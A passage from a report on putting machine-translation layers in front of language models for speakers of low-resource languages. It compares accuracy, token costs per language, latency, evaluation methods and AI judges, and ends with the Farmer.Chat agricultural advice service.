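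Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, removed the country clue by naming the country in both versions of every local question. They tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 13 languages. The local questions came mostly from regional exams. Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English, and native speakers discarded poor translations. For comparison, they used culturally neutral questions from Global-MMLU.

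They wanted to separate how well a model reads a language from how much local knowledge the language brings out. They assumed that the chance of a right answer depends only on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They estimated each model's ability separately for each language and type of question. The gap is ability in the local language minus ability in English, so a negative gap means that the model does better in English. The neutral questions measure only reading skill, while the local questions also measure access to local knowledge, so the difference between the two gaps should reflect only that access.

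| Languages, from least to most resourced | Gap on neutral questions | Gap on local questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance in Telugu or Nepali falls to about 31% for a neutral question but only to 53% for a local one. From this smaller drop, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the local language gives better access to local knowledge, but that the model's weak reading skill in that language hides the advantage.

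Part of the difference could come from translation. The neutral questions were written in English and the local ones in the local language, so the two sets were translated in opposite directions. The method assumes that translation leaves a question's difficulty unchanged. If translation makes questions harder, the method overestimates the knowledge advantage.

An operator should look at the gap between English and the local language on local questions, because it shows the net effect of translation on the user. On average, that gap favours English in the less-resourced languages. But the four commercial models, which read these languages best, answered most local questions better in the local language, even when the country was named. For a strong model and a language like Telugu, translating a local question probably makes the answer worse.

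None of the 13 languages is from sub-Saharan Africa, where the evidence leans toward English. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5, on facts about Nigeria. On questions about national statistics, the leading models did best in English, followed by Nigerian Pidgin, then Hausa and Igbo, and worst in Yoruba. This is unsurprising, since English is Nigeria's official language and the government publishes its statistics in English.

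The language in which knowledge is written seems to matter a good deal. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models did better in English by 0.24 on Greek myths and 0.18 on Egyptian myths, which most people now read about in English. They did better in Chinese on Chinese myths, by 0.07, and in Finnish on Finnish myths, by 0.06. For many African languages, official knowledge is in English or French and much of the rest is unwritten, so there is less for a question in the local language to draw out.

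Even in large languages, prompting in the local language gives mixed results on questions about values and manners. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models with surveys in 16 societies. Local-language prompts made the models' answers differ more between societies, but in a closer check on four societies, the larger differences matched the surveys better for only two of four models. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that nearly all of 26 models had lower cultural alignment scores in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English.

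### Politeness, kinship and hearsay

English can express most distinctions that its grammar does not mark, but only if the translator adds words. In Cusco Quechua, one ending shows that the speaker knows something first-hand and another shows that someone told them. If a mother uses the second ending to say that the nurse vaccinated her child, she is reporting what she heard. A careful translator would add "I was told that". A translation that leaves this out presents hearsay as fact, and a medical assistant may rely on it.

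Outbound translation has the reverse problem, because the translator must supply distinctions that the English answer lacks. For example, Japanese verbs show how polite the speaker is being, but the English "you should see a doctor" doesn't indicate which level of politeness to use. The outbound translator usually doesn't see the user's message, so it can't match the user's tone.

Common tests miss these errors. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) notes that comparisons of chatbots with human translators score literal accuracy and ignore whether the text has the formality, directness and softening that Japanese readers expect. Round-trip tests can also miss these errors, since rudeness in the Japanese may disappear when the text is translated back into English. Even so, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* found that implicit meaning was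 Gemini 3 Flash's weakest category, scoring 86.2 compared with 89.6 for plain logical meaning.

The simplest fix is to give the outbound translator the user's original message and a line about who is speaking to whom. Earlier work found that telling the translator the purpose and audience improves translations overall, but it did not measure formality or directness.

### Remedies and their evidence

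The service can search a collection of local material, such as crop guides, clinic lists or regulations, and add the relevant passages to the model's prompt. This is the only remedy here that can supply knowledge the model lacks. It requires digital documents, someone to keep them current, and a search program that can match a Luganda question to an English or Luganda page. If the pages are in Luganda, the translation layer must translate them too, and any mistakes end up in text that the model is instructed to trust.

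The best measurement comes from Lin and colleagues, who used ordinary web search rather than a local collection. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 37.9% to 44.5%, and on the hardest questions from 10.1% to 18.5%. It barely helped Alibaba's Qwen-Max and slightly lowered Qwen3's score, so search helps only if the model can use what it finds. Translating the questions into English lowered Gemini's score by 8.1 points, more than the 6.6 that search had added. An operator should therefore search with the user's original question as well as the English translation.

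*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) tried a simpler version, adding cultural facts written by language models to the prompt. Facts in Arabic or Indonesian helped most, but by only 1.2 points on average. Adding facts that a model already holds can help it use them, but can't supply information it lacks. None of these experiments combined a translation layer with retrieval from local documents in a low-resource language.

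The operator can add the user's country, and perhaps district, to the English prompt. This takes almost no effort and should fix cases like the satellite question. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it won't fully close the gap with local-language prompts, since the strongest models still did better in the local language when the prompt named the country. The study did not test prompts without the country, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

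The translator can leave words such as *ssenga*, variety names and the titles of offices untranslated in the English, preferably with a short explanation. Speakers of the language must compile a list of such words, and the method works only if the model knows the word or the explanation is good. None of these studies measured the method separately. The closest evidence is from Mondshine and colleagues, who found that leaving a passage in its original language helped when the model had to copy an answer from it, which is a different task.

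**Sending cultural questions to direct inference.** The service can skip translation for questions that depend on local knowledge, but it then needs a program to recognise them and a model that reads the language well. Liu and colleagues' example of the Chinese script shows how loosely even GPT-4o identified such questions. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found an average gain of 8.8 points from asking about Chinese culture in Chinese and 15.7 from asking about Indonesian culture in Indonesian. However, models with little Persian training did better in English than in Persian. The evidence from Nigeria suggests that sending a Yoruba question about national statistics to direct inference would make the answer worse.

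When it is unclear which language will work better, the service can ask the question in both. In the mythology study, combining answers to English and local-language versions of a question recovered more correct answers than asking the same number of differently worded versions in English alone. The operator pays for at least two answers, though, and needs a way to choose between them when they disagree.

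## What the layer costs and who pays

A translation layer adds the price of two translations to every question. But it can make the answering model cheaper, because AI companies charge by the token and most low-resource languages take more tokens than English to say the same thing. Whether the layer saves money depends on the language, the model and above all the price of translation.

### Why some languages need more tokens

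Most language models use a list of tokens built by byte-pair encoding, which Churchill and Skiena (2026) explain in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*. The method starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large collection of text, and adds that pair to the list as a new token. It repeats this until the list is full. In mostly English text, "t" and "h" become "th" and then "the", and common English words end up as single tokens.

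A script that is rare in the tokenizer's training text gets few merges. Computers store each Odia or Amharic character as three bytes, so a character missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary can take up to three tokens. Yoruba uses Latin letters, but its tone marks and underdots also break words into small pieces.

The model processes text token by token, so extra tokens also mean more computing and a longer wait. They use up more of the context window too, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once.

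### From the first estimates to current tokenizers

In 2023 Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. In October 2024 the World Bank researchers Solatorio, Vicente and colleagues estimated in *Double Jeopardy and Climate Impact in the Use of Large Language Models* that about 1.5 billion people, mostly in lower-middle-income countries, could pay 4 to 6 times what English speakers pay to use OpenAI's models. In one of their examples, a passage took 49 tokens in English and 360 in Telugu, although the Telugu had fewer characters.

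That estimate is now out of date for the largest languages. The range of 4 to 6 fits GPT-4's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which OpenAI has since replaced. The table gives r, the number of tokens a language needs per English token for the same content. The figures for the African languages and Guarani come from *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026), which used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The figures for the Indian languages come from *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026), which used 2,009 translated sentences from FLORES-200.

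| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| Wolof | 1.98 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| Guarani | 2.53 | 2.11 | 2.37 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | 4.49 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 7.69 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 |

Hindi and Bengali speakers, who number in the hundreds of millions, used to pay about five times the English price and now pay less than double. For Santali, which has its own script, the ratio to English got slightly worse. Odia still costs almost three times as much as Bengali on the same tokenizer.

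The ratio also varies with the kind of text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports a ratio of 2.37 for Yoruba on GPT-4o's tokenizer, compared with 3.14 in the table. The text it measured was programming lessons, which keep many English terms.

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) covers 20 African languages and 11 tokenizers, more than any other study, but it reports tokens per word rather than r. A single Zulu word can hold what English spreads over several, so counting by the word overstates r for Zulu. Somide gives it 2.26, compared with Câmara's 1.62. Somide's figure for Yoruba, 1.85, is probably too low because Yoruba words are short. Somide gives Amharic 7.36, while Churchill and Skiena, who compared whole sentences from the same collection, found 5.91.

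### When the layer is cheaper

Let q and a be the lengths of the question and the answer in English tokens, and let pi and po be the model's prices per input and output token. Direct inference costs r(q·pi + a·po), because both the question and the answer are in the user's language. The layer costs q·pi + a·po + T, where T pays for both translations. The layer is therefore cheaper when

(r − 1)(q·pi + a·po) > T

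If the translator is a language model with prices ti per input token and to per output token, T is the sum of four costs. The translator reads the question in the user's language (r·q·ti), writes it in English (q·to), reads the English answer (a·ti) and writes it in the user's language (r·a·to). The last cost is usually the largest, because output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens and the answer is usually longer than the question.

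On 5 November 2026, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The smaller GPT-5 mini, which uses the same tokenizer, cost $0.25 and $2. With GPT-5, 1,000 English exchanges, each with a 100-token question and a 300-token answer, cost $3.13. The same exchanges in Odia, without a translation layer, cost 5.01 times as much, or $15.66.

With a layer, GPT-5 still costs $3.13 per 1,000 exchanges. For each exchange, GPT-5 mini reads 501 Odia tokens and writes 100 English ones, then reads 300 English tokens and writes 1,503 Odia ones. This translation adds $3.41, for a total of $6.53, less than half the price of direct inference. The table repeats the calculation for other languages, using the values of r given above.

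| Language | Direct inference | Layer, GPT-5 mini translates | Layer, GPT-5 translates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | $4.44 | $4.29 | $8.94 |
| Hindi | $4.91 | $4.38 | $9.41 |
| Yoruba | $9.81 | $5.36 | $14.31 |
| Odia | $15.66 | $6.53 | $20.16 |
| Amharic | $21.13 | $7.63 | $25.63 |

The last column is always the most expensive. When the answering model also does the translating, T already includes r·q·pi and r·a·po, which together are the whole cost of direct inference. Self-translation in both directions therefore can't save money, though it can improve answers.

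A layer saves money only if the translator is much cheaper per token than the answering model. GPT-5 mini costs a fifth as much as GPT-5, and at that ratio the layer is cheaper for any language with r above about 1.36. It saves only 15 cents per 1,000 questions in Swahili but $13.50 in Amharic, provided the cheaper model writes acceptable Amharic.

Commercial translation services usually charge by the character. An English token is about five characters long, so 1,000 of these exchanges contain about 2 million characters to translate. The layer costs more than direct inference if the service charges more than about $6 per million characters for Odia or about 90 cents for Hindi.

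Text that is in English under both methods doesn't change the difference in cost between them. If an operator adds a 2,000-token English farming guide to every prompt, both methods cost another $2.50 per 1,000 questions.

### Hidden reasoning and long conversations

Companies generally charge for a model's reasoning as output even when the user can't see it, and that reasoning is usually in English. If GPT-5 writes 1,000 tokens of English reasoning per question, 1,000 questions cost $10 more with or without the layer. In Odia the layer still saves about $9, but that is 36% of the bill instead of 58%. In Hindi the saving shrinks to less than 4%.

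If a model reasons in Odia instead, the same steps take about 5,000 tokens. Direct inference would cost another $40 per 1,000 questions, and the layer would compare much better on cost. An operator can check for this by asking the model the same questions in both languages and comparing the reasoning tokens billed.

The translator may also generate reasoning tokens. Two translations with 250 reasoning tokens each would add $1 per 1,000 questions at GPT-5 mini's price, which is more than the layer saves in Hindi. Operators can often reduce the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists five levels of reasoning effort. Some models also add a fixed number of tokens to every request, and *M-GATE* (2026) found that this addition was sometimes as long as the sentence being sent. A layer that translates with a language model makes three requests per question instead of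 one, so it pays for these extra tokens three times.

Long conversations favour the layer. A chatbot has no memory between requests, so the operator typically resends the whole conversation with each new message. With direct inference, the whole history is in the expensive language. A layer can keep the history in English and translate only the latest message and reply. Over ten exchanges of the length used above, without reasoning, 1,000 Hindi conversations cost about $84 with direct inference and $66 with the layer, a saving of 21%, compared with 11% for a single question.

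*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) adds that some companies charge more per token for long prompts. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, a French conversation passed that limit at turn 29 and an English one at turn 41, and between those turns the French one cost 2.8 times as much. Few people asking for farming advice will get that far. Caching, which discounts text the model has recently read, shrinks English's cost advantage. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list shows GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens, or 10 cents when the text is cached.

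### Changing the model instead

An operator whose only problem is cost may do better to switch models. Somide found that Amharic takes 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokenizer, but only 2.47 times as many with Gemma 4's. *M-GATE* estimated that the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one company's tokenizer as with another's. Somide therefore advises builders to work directly in a language when a model handles it well enough, and to translate through English mainly when none does.

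Price differences between models can also be larger than those between languages. Arimbur and colleagues priced an imaginary customer service chatbot that handles 100,000 chats a month. On GPT-5 mini, it would cost about 9,400 rupees in English and 47,300 in Odia. On Sarvam 105B, a model from an Indian company, it would cost about 5,100 rupees in Odia, less than GPT-5 mini in English. The comparison does not account for the quality of the answers.

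Comparing companies' prices per token can be misleading because their tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Serval counted about 84,000 tokens for a set of English news texts with the tokenizer of Anthropic's current Claude models, and 52,000 to 54,000 with the other tokenizers tested. Comparing what each company charges for the same document is safer.

### Delay, speech and mobile data

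A model writes its answer one token at a time, so an Odia answer, which has about five times as many tokens as an English one, takes about five times as long to write. A translation layer always writes more text than direct inference because it produces the question in English, the answer in English and then the answer in Odia. It can still finish sooner if the translator is fast. If the answering model writes 100 tokens a second and the translator writes 300, direct inference in Odia takes 15 seconds and the layer takes a little over 8. In Hindi, both take about 5 seconds.

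Users may care more about how long they wait for the first word. With direct inference, they can read the answer as the model writes it. A translation layer has to translate the whole question first, then wait for at least one full English sentence before it can translate anything back.

Speech often costs more than all the text processing. OpenAI charges 1.7 cents a minute for live transcription, so transcribing 1,000 spoken questions of 20 seconds each costs $5.67, nearly twice the price of 1,000 English text exchanges. Its GPT-Live models, which listen and answer aloud, cost 5 cents per active minute, so two active minutes cost as much as 32 English text exchanges. Both methods need speech recognition, unless the model accepts audio directly.

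An operator can avoid these charges by running a free speech recogniser such as Omnilingual ASR, but then has to pay for the computer. On a modest machine, the more accurate versions also run slowly enough that the user has to wait.

A translation layer on a server adds nothing to the user's mobile data, because only the question and the final answer travel to and from the phone. Spoken answers use more data. A 300-token answer takes about 4.5 kilobytes as Odia text, but read aloud it lasts nearly two minutes and takes about 240 kilobytes even when heavily compressed. The user pays for the data, or for the call minutes if the service works by phone.

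### Fixed costs and who bears them

The sums so far assume that a usable translation system already exists. If it doesn't, someone has to pay for one up front. The largest expense is often translated sentences. Alastruey and colleagues' retrieval method, for example, worked best with at least 30,000 of them. At the FLORES average of 21 words a sentence, that is 630,000 words, which would cost $63,000 to translate at an assumed rate of 10 cents a word.

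The layer saves $9.13 in tokens per 1,000 Odia questions, so it would have to handle about 7 million of them to recover that sum. For a language with r close to Hindi's, it would need about 120 million. Most languages without a translator have too few speakers to ask that many questions, so building one for them is worthwhile only if it gives people better answers. A native-language model usually has larger fixed costs.

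Running a small translator such as NLLB-200 on a laptop is cheap by comparison. If the laptop draws 60 watts and spends a minute on each exchange, 1,000 exchanges use one kilowatt-hour. But the laptop can handle at most 1,440 exchanges a day, and someone has to keep it working. Running the answering model locally as well removes the per-token bill, but the extra tokens still take up memory and time. Roy and colleagues found that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 times as many with the tokenizers of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

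Staff time is the main running cost in a careful service. Reviewing the 260 flagged Marathi translations in every 1,000 takes nearly nine hours at two minutes each. Even at $5 an hour, that costs $43, more than six times the price of the whole Odia layer in the example. Someone also has to extend the glossary and repeat the tests whenever the operator changes a model or translator.

These costs fall on different people. The service that runs the layer pays for tokens and speech, usually in dollars. Somide notes that a dollar cost about 900 naira in January 2024 and about 1,360 in June 2026, so a Nigerian service with an unchanged dollar bill now pays 51% more in naira. Solatorio and colleagues point out that a price that is the same everywhere takes a larger share of earnings in a poor country.

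Users pay for the phone and the data, and they spend time waiting for responses and confirming that the service recognized their speech correctly. If the service charged by the token, an Amharic speaker would pay several times as much as an English speaker for the same advice. Most public services will probably have to pay the difference themselves or find a donor to cover it.

Donors and governments are the most likely to pay the fixed costs, because a translator for a small language rarely earns enough to interest a company. Grants suit data collection, which has an end, better than upkeep. If a translator's funding stops after two years, it will still be running, without updates, when the models around it have changed. A government that already has to serve people in the language has a reason to keep paying, and it can spread the cost over health, farming and schools.

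### Which costs will remain

Token prices are falling fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates were 5- to 10-fold a year in *The Price of Progress* (2025) and 9- to 900-fold in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* by Epoch's Ben Cottier.

If prices fell 13-fold a year, the $9.13 that the layer saves on 1,000 Odia questions would shrink to 70 cents in one year and 5 cents in two. OpenAI already sells GPT-6 Luna for 5 cents per million input tokens and 25 cents per million output tokens on its discounted "flex" tier, which it is phasing out. If that model uses GPT-5's tokenizer, answering 1,000 questions directly in Odia would cost about 40 cents.

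Prices may fall more slowly for the people who most need a layer. Epoch measures the price of reaching a given score on tests that are mostly in English, and a cheap model that matches last year's best one in English may still be far behind it in Odia or Fon. Operators also tend to move to newer models instead of paying less for the same quality. GPT-6.2 Sol costs as much per output token as GPT-5 and more per input token. The ratio r won't fall by itself either, as Santali shows.

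Even so, tokens will probably become a minor expense, so saving them will be a poor reason to build a translation layer. The cost of reviewers, glossary writers and people who translate training sentences won't fall 13-fold each year. It also grows with the number of languages, since a glossary written for Luganda is little use in Acholi.

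## Testing the chain and running it as a service

An operator has to find out how often its own translation layer gives users correct answers and how often it gives dangerous ones. It can't learn this from published benchmarks, because hardly any contain the questions its users will ask. Most of the examples here come from farming, where organisations have written in the most detail about running a translation layer.

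### The test, in order

The operator first collects questions that speakers wrote or spoke themselves, since questions translated from English make a layer look better than it is. If the service already has users, its own records are the best source. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digital Green does this for its advice service, Farmer.Chat. The team groups farmers' questions by similarity and starts with the roughly one-fifth of question types that make up 70% of the volume, then adds unusual questions and ones where the model's confidence seemed low. A new service can ask speakers of different ages and from different districts what they would want to know, and record them asking it.

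Someone then has to type out the recordings exactly, which is difficult. Digital Green audited 825 transcribed recordings for *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*. In 183 of them, the transcriber had added the standard spelling beside what the farmer said. In 47 of the 157 recordings with several speakers, the transcript included someone else's words. A speech recogniser tested against such a transcript scores higher if it includes those words too.

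Two hundred questions are a workable start. If the translation layer and direct inference are compared on the same questions, and only one of them is right on 30% of those questions, the measured difference in accuracy has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points with 200 questions and about 5 with 400. A 4-point lead for the layer on 200 questions is therefore inconclusive.

Next, the operator puts every question through both methods, with the same answering model, the same English instructions and the same local documents. Graders see both final answers in the user's language, in random order, without knowing which is which. In a similar comparison by Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, four agronomists chose between answers from an ordinary and a specially trained version of GPT-4o mini, and preferred the trained version on 203 of 308 questions. The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in the design.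 Each agronomist saw different questions, so the researchers could not measure how often the agronomists agreed, and the agronomists had to pick a winner even when the answers were equally good. A test of a translation layer should give some questions to two graders and let them answer "no difference" or "neither is acceptable".

Speakers then give each answer separate grades for correctness, clarity and harm. Grading correctness and harm requires someone who knows the subject, such as a nurse or farm adviser. To test clarity, it is better to have an ordinary user explain the answer's instructions in their own words. If users will hear the answers, graders should hear them too. In one study of Fongbe, a language of Benin, graders rated their own speaking at 4.6 out of 5 but their reading at 3.0 and writing at 2.0.

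Digital Green's routine is a good model for keeping graders consistent. Two reviewers independently score 20% of the answers, and a senior agronomist settles any disagreement of more than one point. Previously scored answers make up another 10% of each reviewer's queue, to show whether standards have drifted. Reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on doses and application rates. They agreed less often on choices such as organic or chemical treatment, where more than one answer can be right.

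Harmful answers should be counted separately, because an average score can hide them. Digital Green excludes any answer that recommends a banned pesticide or leaves out a required safety instruction, however good the rest is. Harmful answers are also rare, which makes it hard to compare systems. On 200 pesticide questions, an automatic check for wrong quantities and reversed instructions found about three answers from the trained system that contradicted expert advice and about six from the ordinary model. That difference could easily be chance. Even if graders find no harmful answers among 200, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. The test should therefore include far more questions about doses, poisons and pregnancy than users normally ask.

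The operator should report results separately for each dialect, and for spoken and typed questions. Digital Green measured 39.5 word errors per 100 words in Hindi and 54.0 in Odia with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the recogniser. In a separate check, a language model judged that the recogniser had missed the farmer's point entirely in 6% of the quietest recordings and 10% of the noisiest. Splitting 200 questions among four dialects leaves 50 for each, with a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so a dialect important to the service needs more questions.

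Testing each program separately is not enough. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* describes a Gikuyu speech recogniser that its developers trained on recordings from Kenyan farmers. It was the best available at the time, but results were much worse when its output was passed to a translation program. The likely cause was the accent marks on "i" and "u", which the programs wrote with different symbols. Gikuyu speakers could understand either version, but the translation programs produced substantially different English. Improving one program may not help the user. In a small Digital Green pilot, cleaning up noisy recordings gave better transcripts but did not change which answers a blind judge preferred.

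Finally, the operator repeats the test whenever it changes the model, translator, recogniser, instructions or glossary. Companies also update commercial models without changing their names, so it is sensible to repeat the test on a schedule too. Graders only need to check answers that differ from last time. The questions should stay private, because otherwise they may end up in a model's training data. The organisations behind the Gikuyu recogniser withheld their set of 114 questions and expert answers for this reason. That set is in English, so it tests the answering model but not the translation layer.

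### Automatic translation scores

Repeated human grading is expensive, so operators are tempted to rely on automatic scores. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, June 2026) checked such scores against speakers' judgement. Four models translated English into Hausa (58 million speakers) and Fongbe (2.3 million). The table gives two automatic scores on 2,500 sentences and the overall rating, from 1 to 5, that three speakers of each language gave to 50 translations.

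| Language | Model | chrF++ | COMET | Speakers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fongbe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.6 | 0.356 | 2.20 |
| Fongbe | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6 | 0.365 | 1.03 |
| Fongbe | GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 0.375 | 1.05 |
| Fongbe | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 5.3 | 0.432 | not rated |
| Hausa | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.4 | 0.597 | 4.19 |
| Hausa | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.5 | 0.584 | 3.37 |
| Hausa | GPT-4o mini | 38.4 | 0.587 | 4.46 |
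| Hausa | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 20.7 | 0.450 | not rated |

For Fongbe, COMET ranks the four models in exactly the reverse order of chrF++. It gives its highest score to Qwen2.5, whose translations did so badly on the other measures that the researchers didn't ask the raters to read them. It gives its lowest score to Gemini, which the speakers liked best. COMET is built on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on 100 languages, including Hausa but not Fongbe, so its Fongbe scores probably reflect something other than translation quality.

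In Hausa, Claude ranks first on every automatic score, but the speakers picked GPT-4o mini as the best system 59% of the time and Claude 28%. chrF++ also doesn't distinguish Gemini from GPT-4o mini, although the speakers rated them more than a point apart. An operator relying on chrF++ would therefore not have known which of the three systems the speakers rated worst.

Part of the problem is that the reference translations were gathered automatically from the web, and a model can lose points for failing to match a bad one. In a sample of 50, the average quality was 2.94 out of 5, and one supposed Fongbe sentence was Chinese.

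Adjovi and colleagues report that chrF++ and the speakers ranked the three Fongbe systems identically, but the paper's own lists put Claude and GPT-4o mini in opposite orders. The lists match only in ranking Gemini first. Even identical rankings would be weak evidence, because with three systems they would occur by chance one time in six.

The study's advice to test on at least 2,500 sentences also has weak support. Claude's BLEU score in Hausa was 2.84 on 1,000 sentences and 14.91 on 10,000. The researchers attribute the difference to sampling, but their margins of error at 10,000 sentences are around 0.2 points, which implies well under one point at 1,000. A 12-point gap looks more like a fault in one of the runs.

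Automatic scores are still useful for detecting a large drop in translation quality. If chrF++ falls from 38 to 21 after an update, a drop as large as the gap between GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5, something has gone wrong. The scores can't show which of two similar systems is better or whether either is good enough for medical advice.

### AI judges

An operator can also ask a language model to grade the answers. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, October 2026) tested how consistent such judges are. The researchers had four open models rate the same texts in 27 languages on a scale of 1 to 5, wording the request nine ways, and collected more than a million scores. Most of the texts were human-written references, so a reliable judge should have rated them about equally well in every language.

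The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the wording of the request 1.2%, and how the two interacted 5.6%. A wording that works with one judge can therefore fail with another. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score given by Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 points and lowered the average given by Cohere's Aya Expanse by 0.32. Aya's score for Yoruba texts fell by 2.16 points on a five-point scale, although the texts had not changed.

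For translations, the researchers used seven of the nine wordings, and the judges' rankings of those seven correlated at an average of 0.46 in high-resource languages and 0.04 in low-resource ones. The correlation measures whether judges react alike to the wording, not whether they agree on which translation is better. Because the texts were good, most scores were close to the maximum, so part of the disagreement may be noise.

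The comparison with human ratings is more useful to an operator. On about 12,500 machine translations involving African languages, the judges' scores correlated with people's at between 0.22 and 0.46. Telling the model to act as an expert evaluator gave 0.37 to 0.42. Translating the text into English and judging the English, which an operator who can't read Luganda will be tempted to do, gave only 0.24 to 0.33, perhaps because the extra translation hides some mistakes and adds others.

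Newer and larger AI judges may do better, and the task matters too. Gemini's grades for the Telugu quiz answers agreed closely with those of native speakers, probably because a quiz question has one right answer. Farming questions often have no single right answer, and when the organisations behind the Gikuyu recogniser compared AI judges with agronomists on English answers, the average scores were similar but the correlations between the two sets of scores were low to medium. Before relying on an AI judge, an operator should have speakers grade about a hundred answers in each language and check that the judge picks out the same bad ones.

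### Safety checks in English and in the user's language

Models' safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, is weaker in many low-resource languages than in English. A translation layer helps because it produces an English question and answer, which the operator can check with its strongest safety tools. With direct inference, the only texts to check are in the low-resource language, which those tools handle worst.

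A filter on the English question can catch someone asking how to poison a neighbour or describing symptoms that need an ambulance, but it can't catch warning signs lost in the inbound translation. If a speaker uses a local euphemism for suicide and the translator renders it literally, the English may look harmless.

Checking the English answer against a list of banned products and the doses in national guidelines can catch the model's mistakes. But this check runs before the answer is translated into the user's language, so it can't catch a translation that drops the "not" from "do not replant the stems".

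Catching that error requires checking the final text. Some checks are simple and don't depend on a model's grasp of the language. A program can confirm that every number, unit and product name in the English answer appears in the translation, and that the translation is in Luganda. To look for reversed instructions, the service can have a different translator turn the final text back into English and compare what each version tells the user to do. Like reading a question back to the user, this can miss errors and raise false alarms. Only a speaker is likely to notice that a warning sounds like a suggestion. For the most dangerous topics, such as pesticide handling, the safest output is a fixed warning that a person has translated and recorded in advance.

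### Farmer.Chat

Digital Green launched Farmer.Chat in Kenya in October 2023. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (*Farmer.Chat*, 2024) describe the early version as a translation layer. Google Translate translated in both directions, GPT-4 selected passages from a library of vetted farming documents, and GPT-3.5 handled most of the other steps. Farmers could speak their questions and listen to the answers. The service supported English, Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Hindi, Odia and Telugu.

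The developers say direct inference gave worse answers, but they give no figures, and the models they tried are now several generations old. *Generative AI for Farming*, from the technology publisher O'Reilly, describes translation as the project's most difficult problem.

| Country | Users by 2024 | Questions | Questions per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 8,805 | 225,500 | 25.6 |
| India | 6,282 | 45,798 | 7.3 |
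| Nigeria | 418 | 3,788 | 9.1 |
| Ethiopia | 105 | 458 | 4.4 |

The service has since passed 1 million installs and 10 million questions, in 15 languages, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. Someone on the project told the foundation that the questions and the service's usability are "the real measure of impact". Usage counts show that people can reach the service and that some of them return, but they don't measure whether the advice is good. A farmer who gets a useless answer and asks again adds two questions to the total. The counts also don't measure how well the service works in each language. Kenyan users asked the most questions per person, but Kenya also had the service first.

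User studies can show what people think of a service and what stops them using it. In January 2024, Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues held 14 group discussions with 199 Kenyan users of Farmer.Chat, and the cost of mobile data came up as a serious obstacle. They recruited people who asked at least two questions a week, which excluded anyone who had tried the service and given up. The research firm 60 Decibels later surveyed 450 Kenyan farmers for its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). Its summary, *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, reports that most were new to digital advice and trusted the AI's guidance. That trust is encouraging if the advice is right, but it makes a fluent wrong answer more dangerous.

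Digital Green's best-documented failures come from speech. According to its September 2026 paper on voice questions, the live service treated each transcript as if the farmer had typed it and had no way to detect a bad one. In its Hindi recordings, the recogniser wrote *dāvā*, a claim, instead of *davā*, a medicine or pesticide, 335 times. It turned *khād*, fertiliser, into *khādya*, food, 194 times, and *pattā*, a leaf, into *patā*, an address, 144 times. All the wrong words are real Hindi words, so a spelling check would not catch them. Digital Green has designed a stage to catch failed transcripts before the model answers, but has not yet measured how well it works.

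### Five services in Kenya and Bihar

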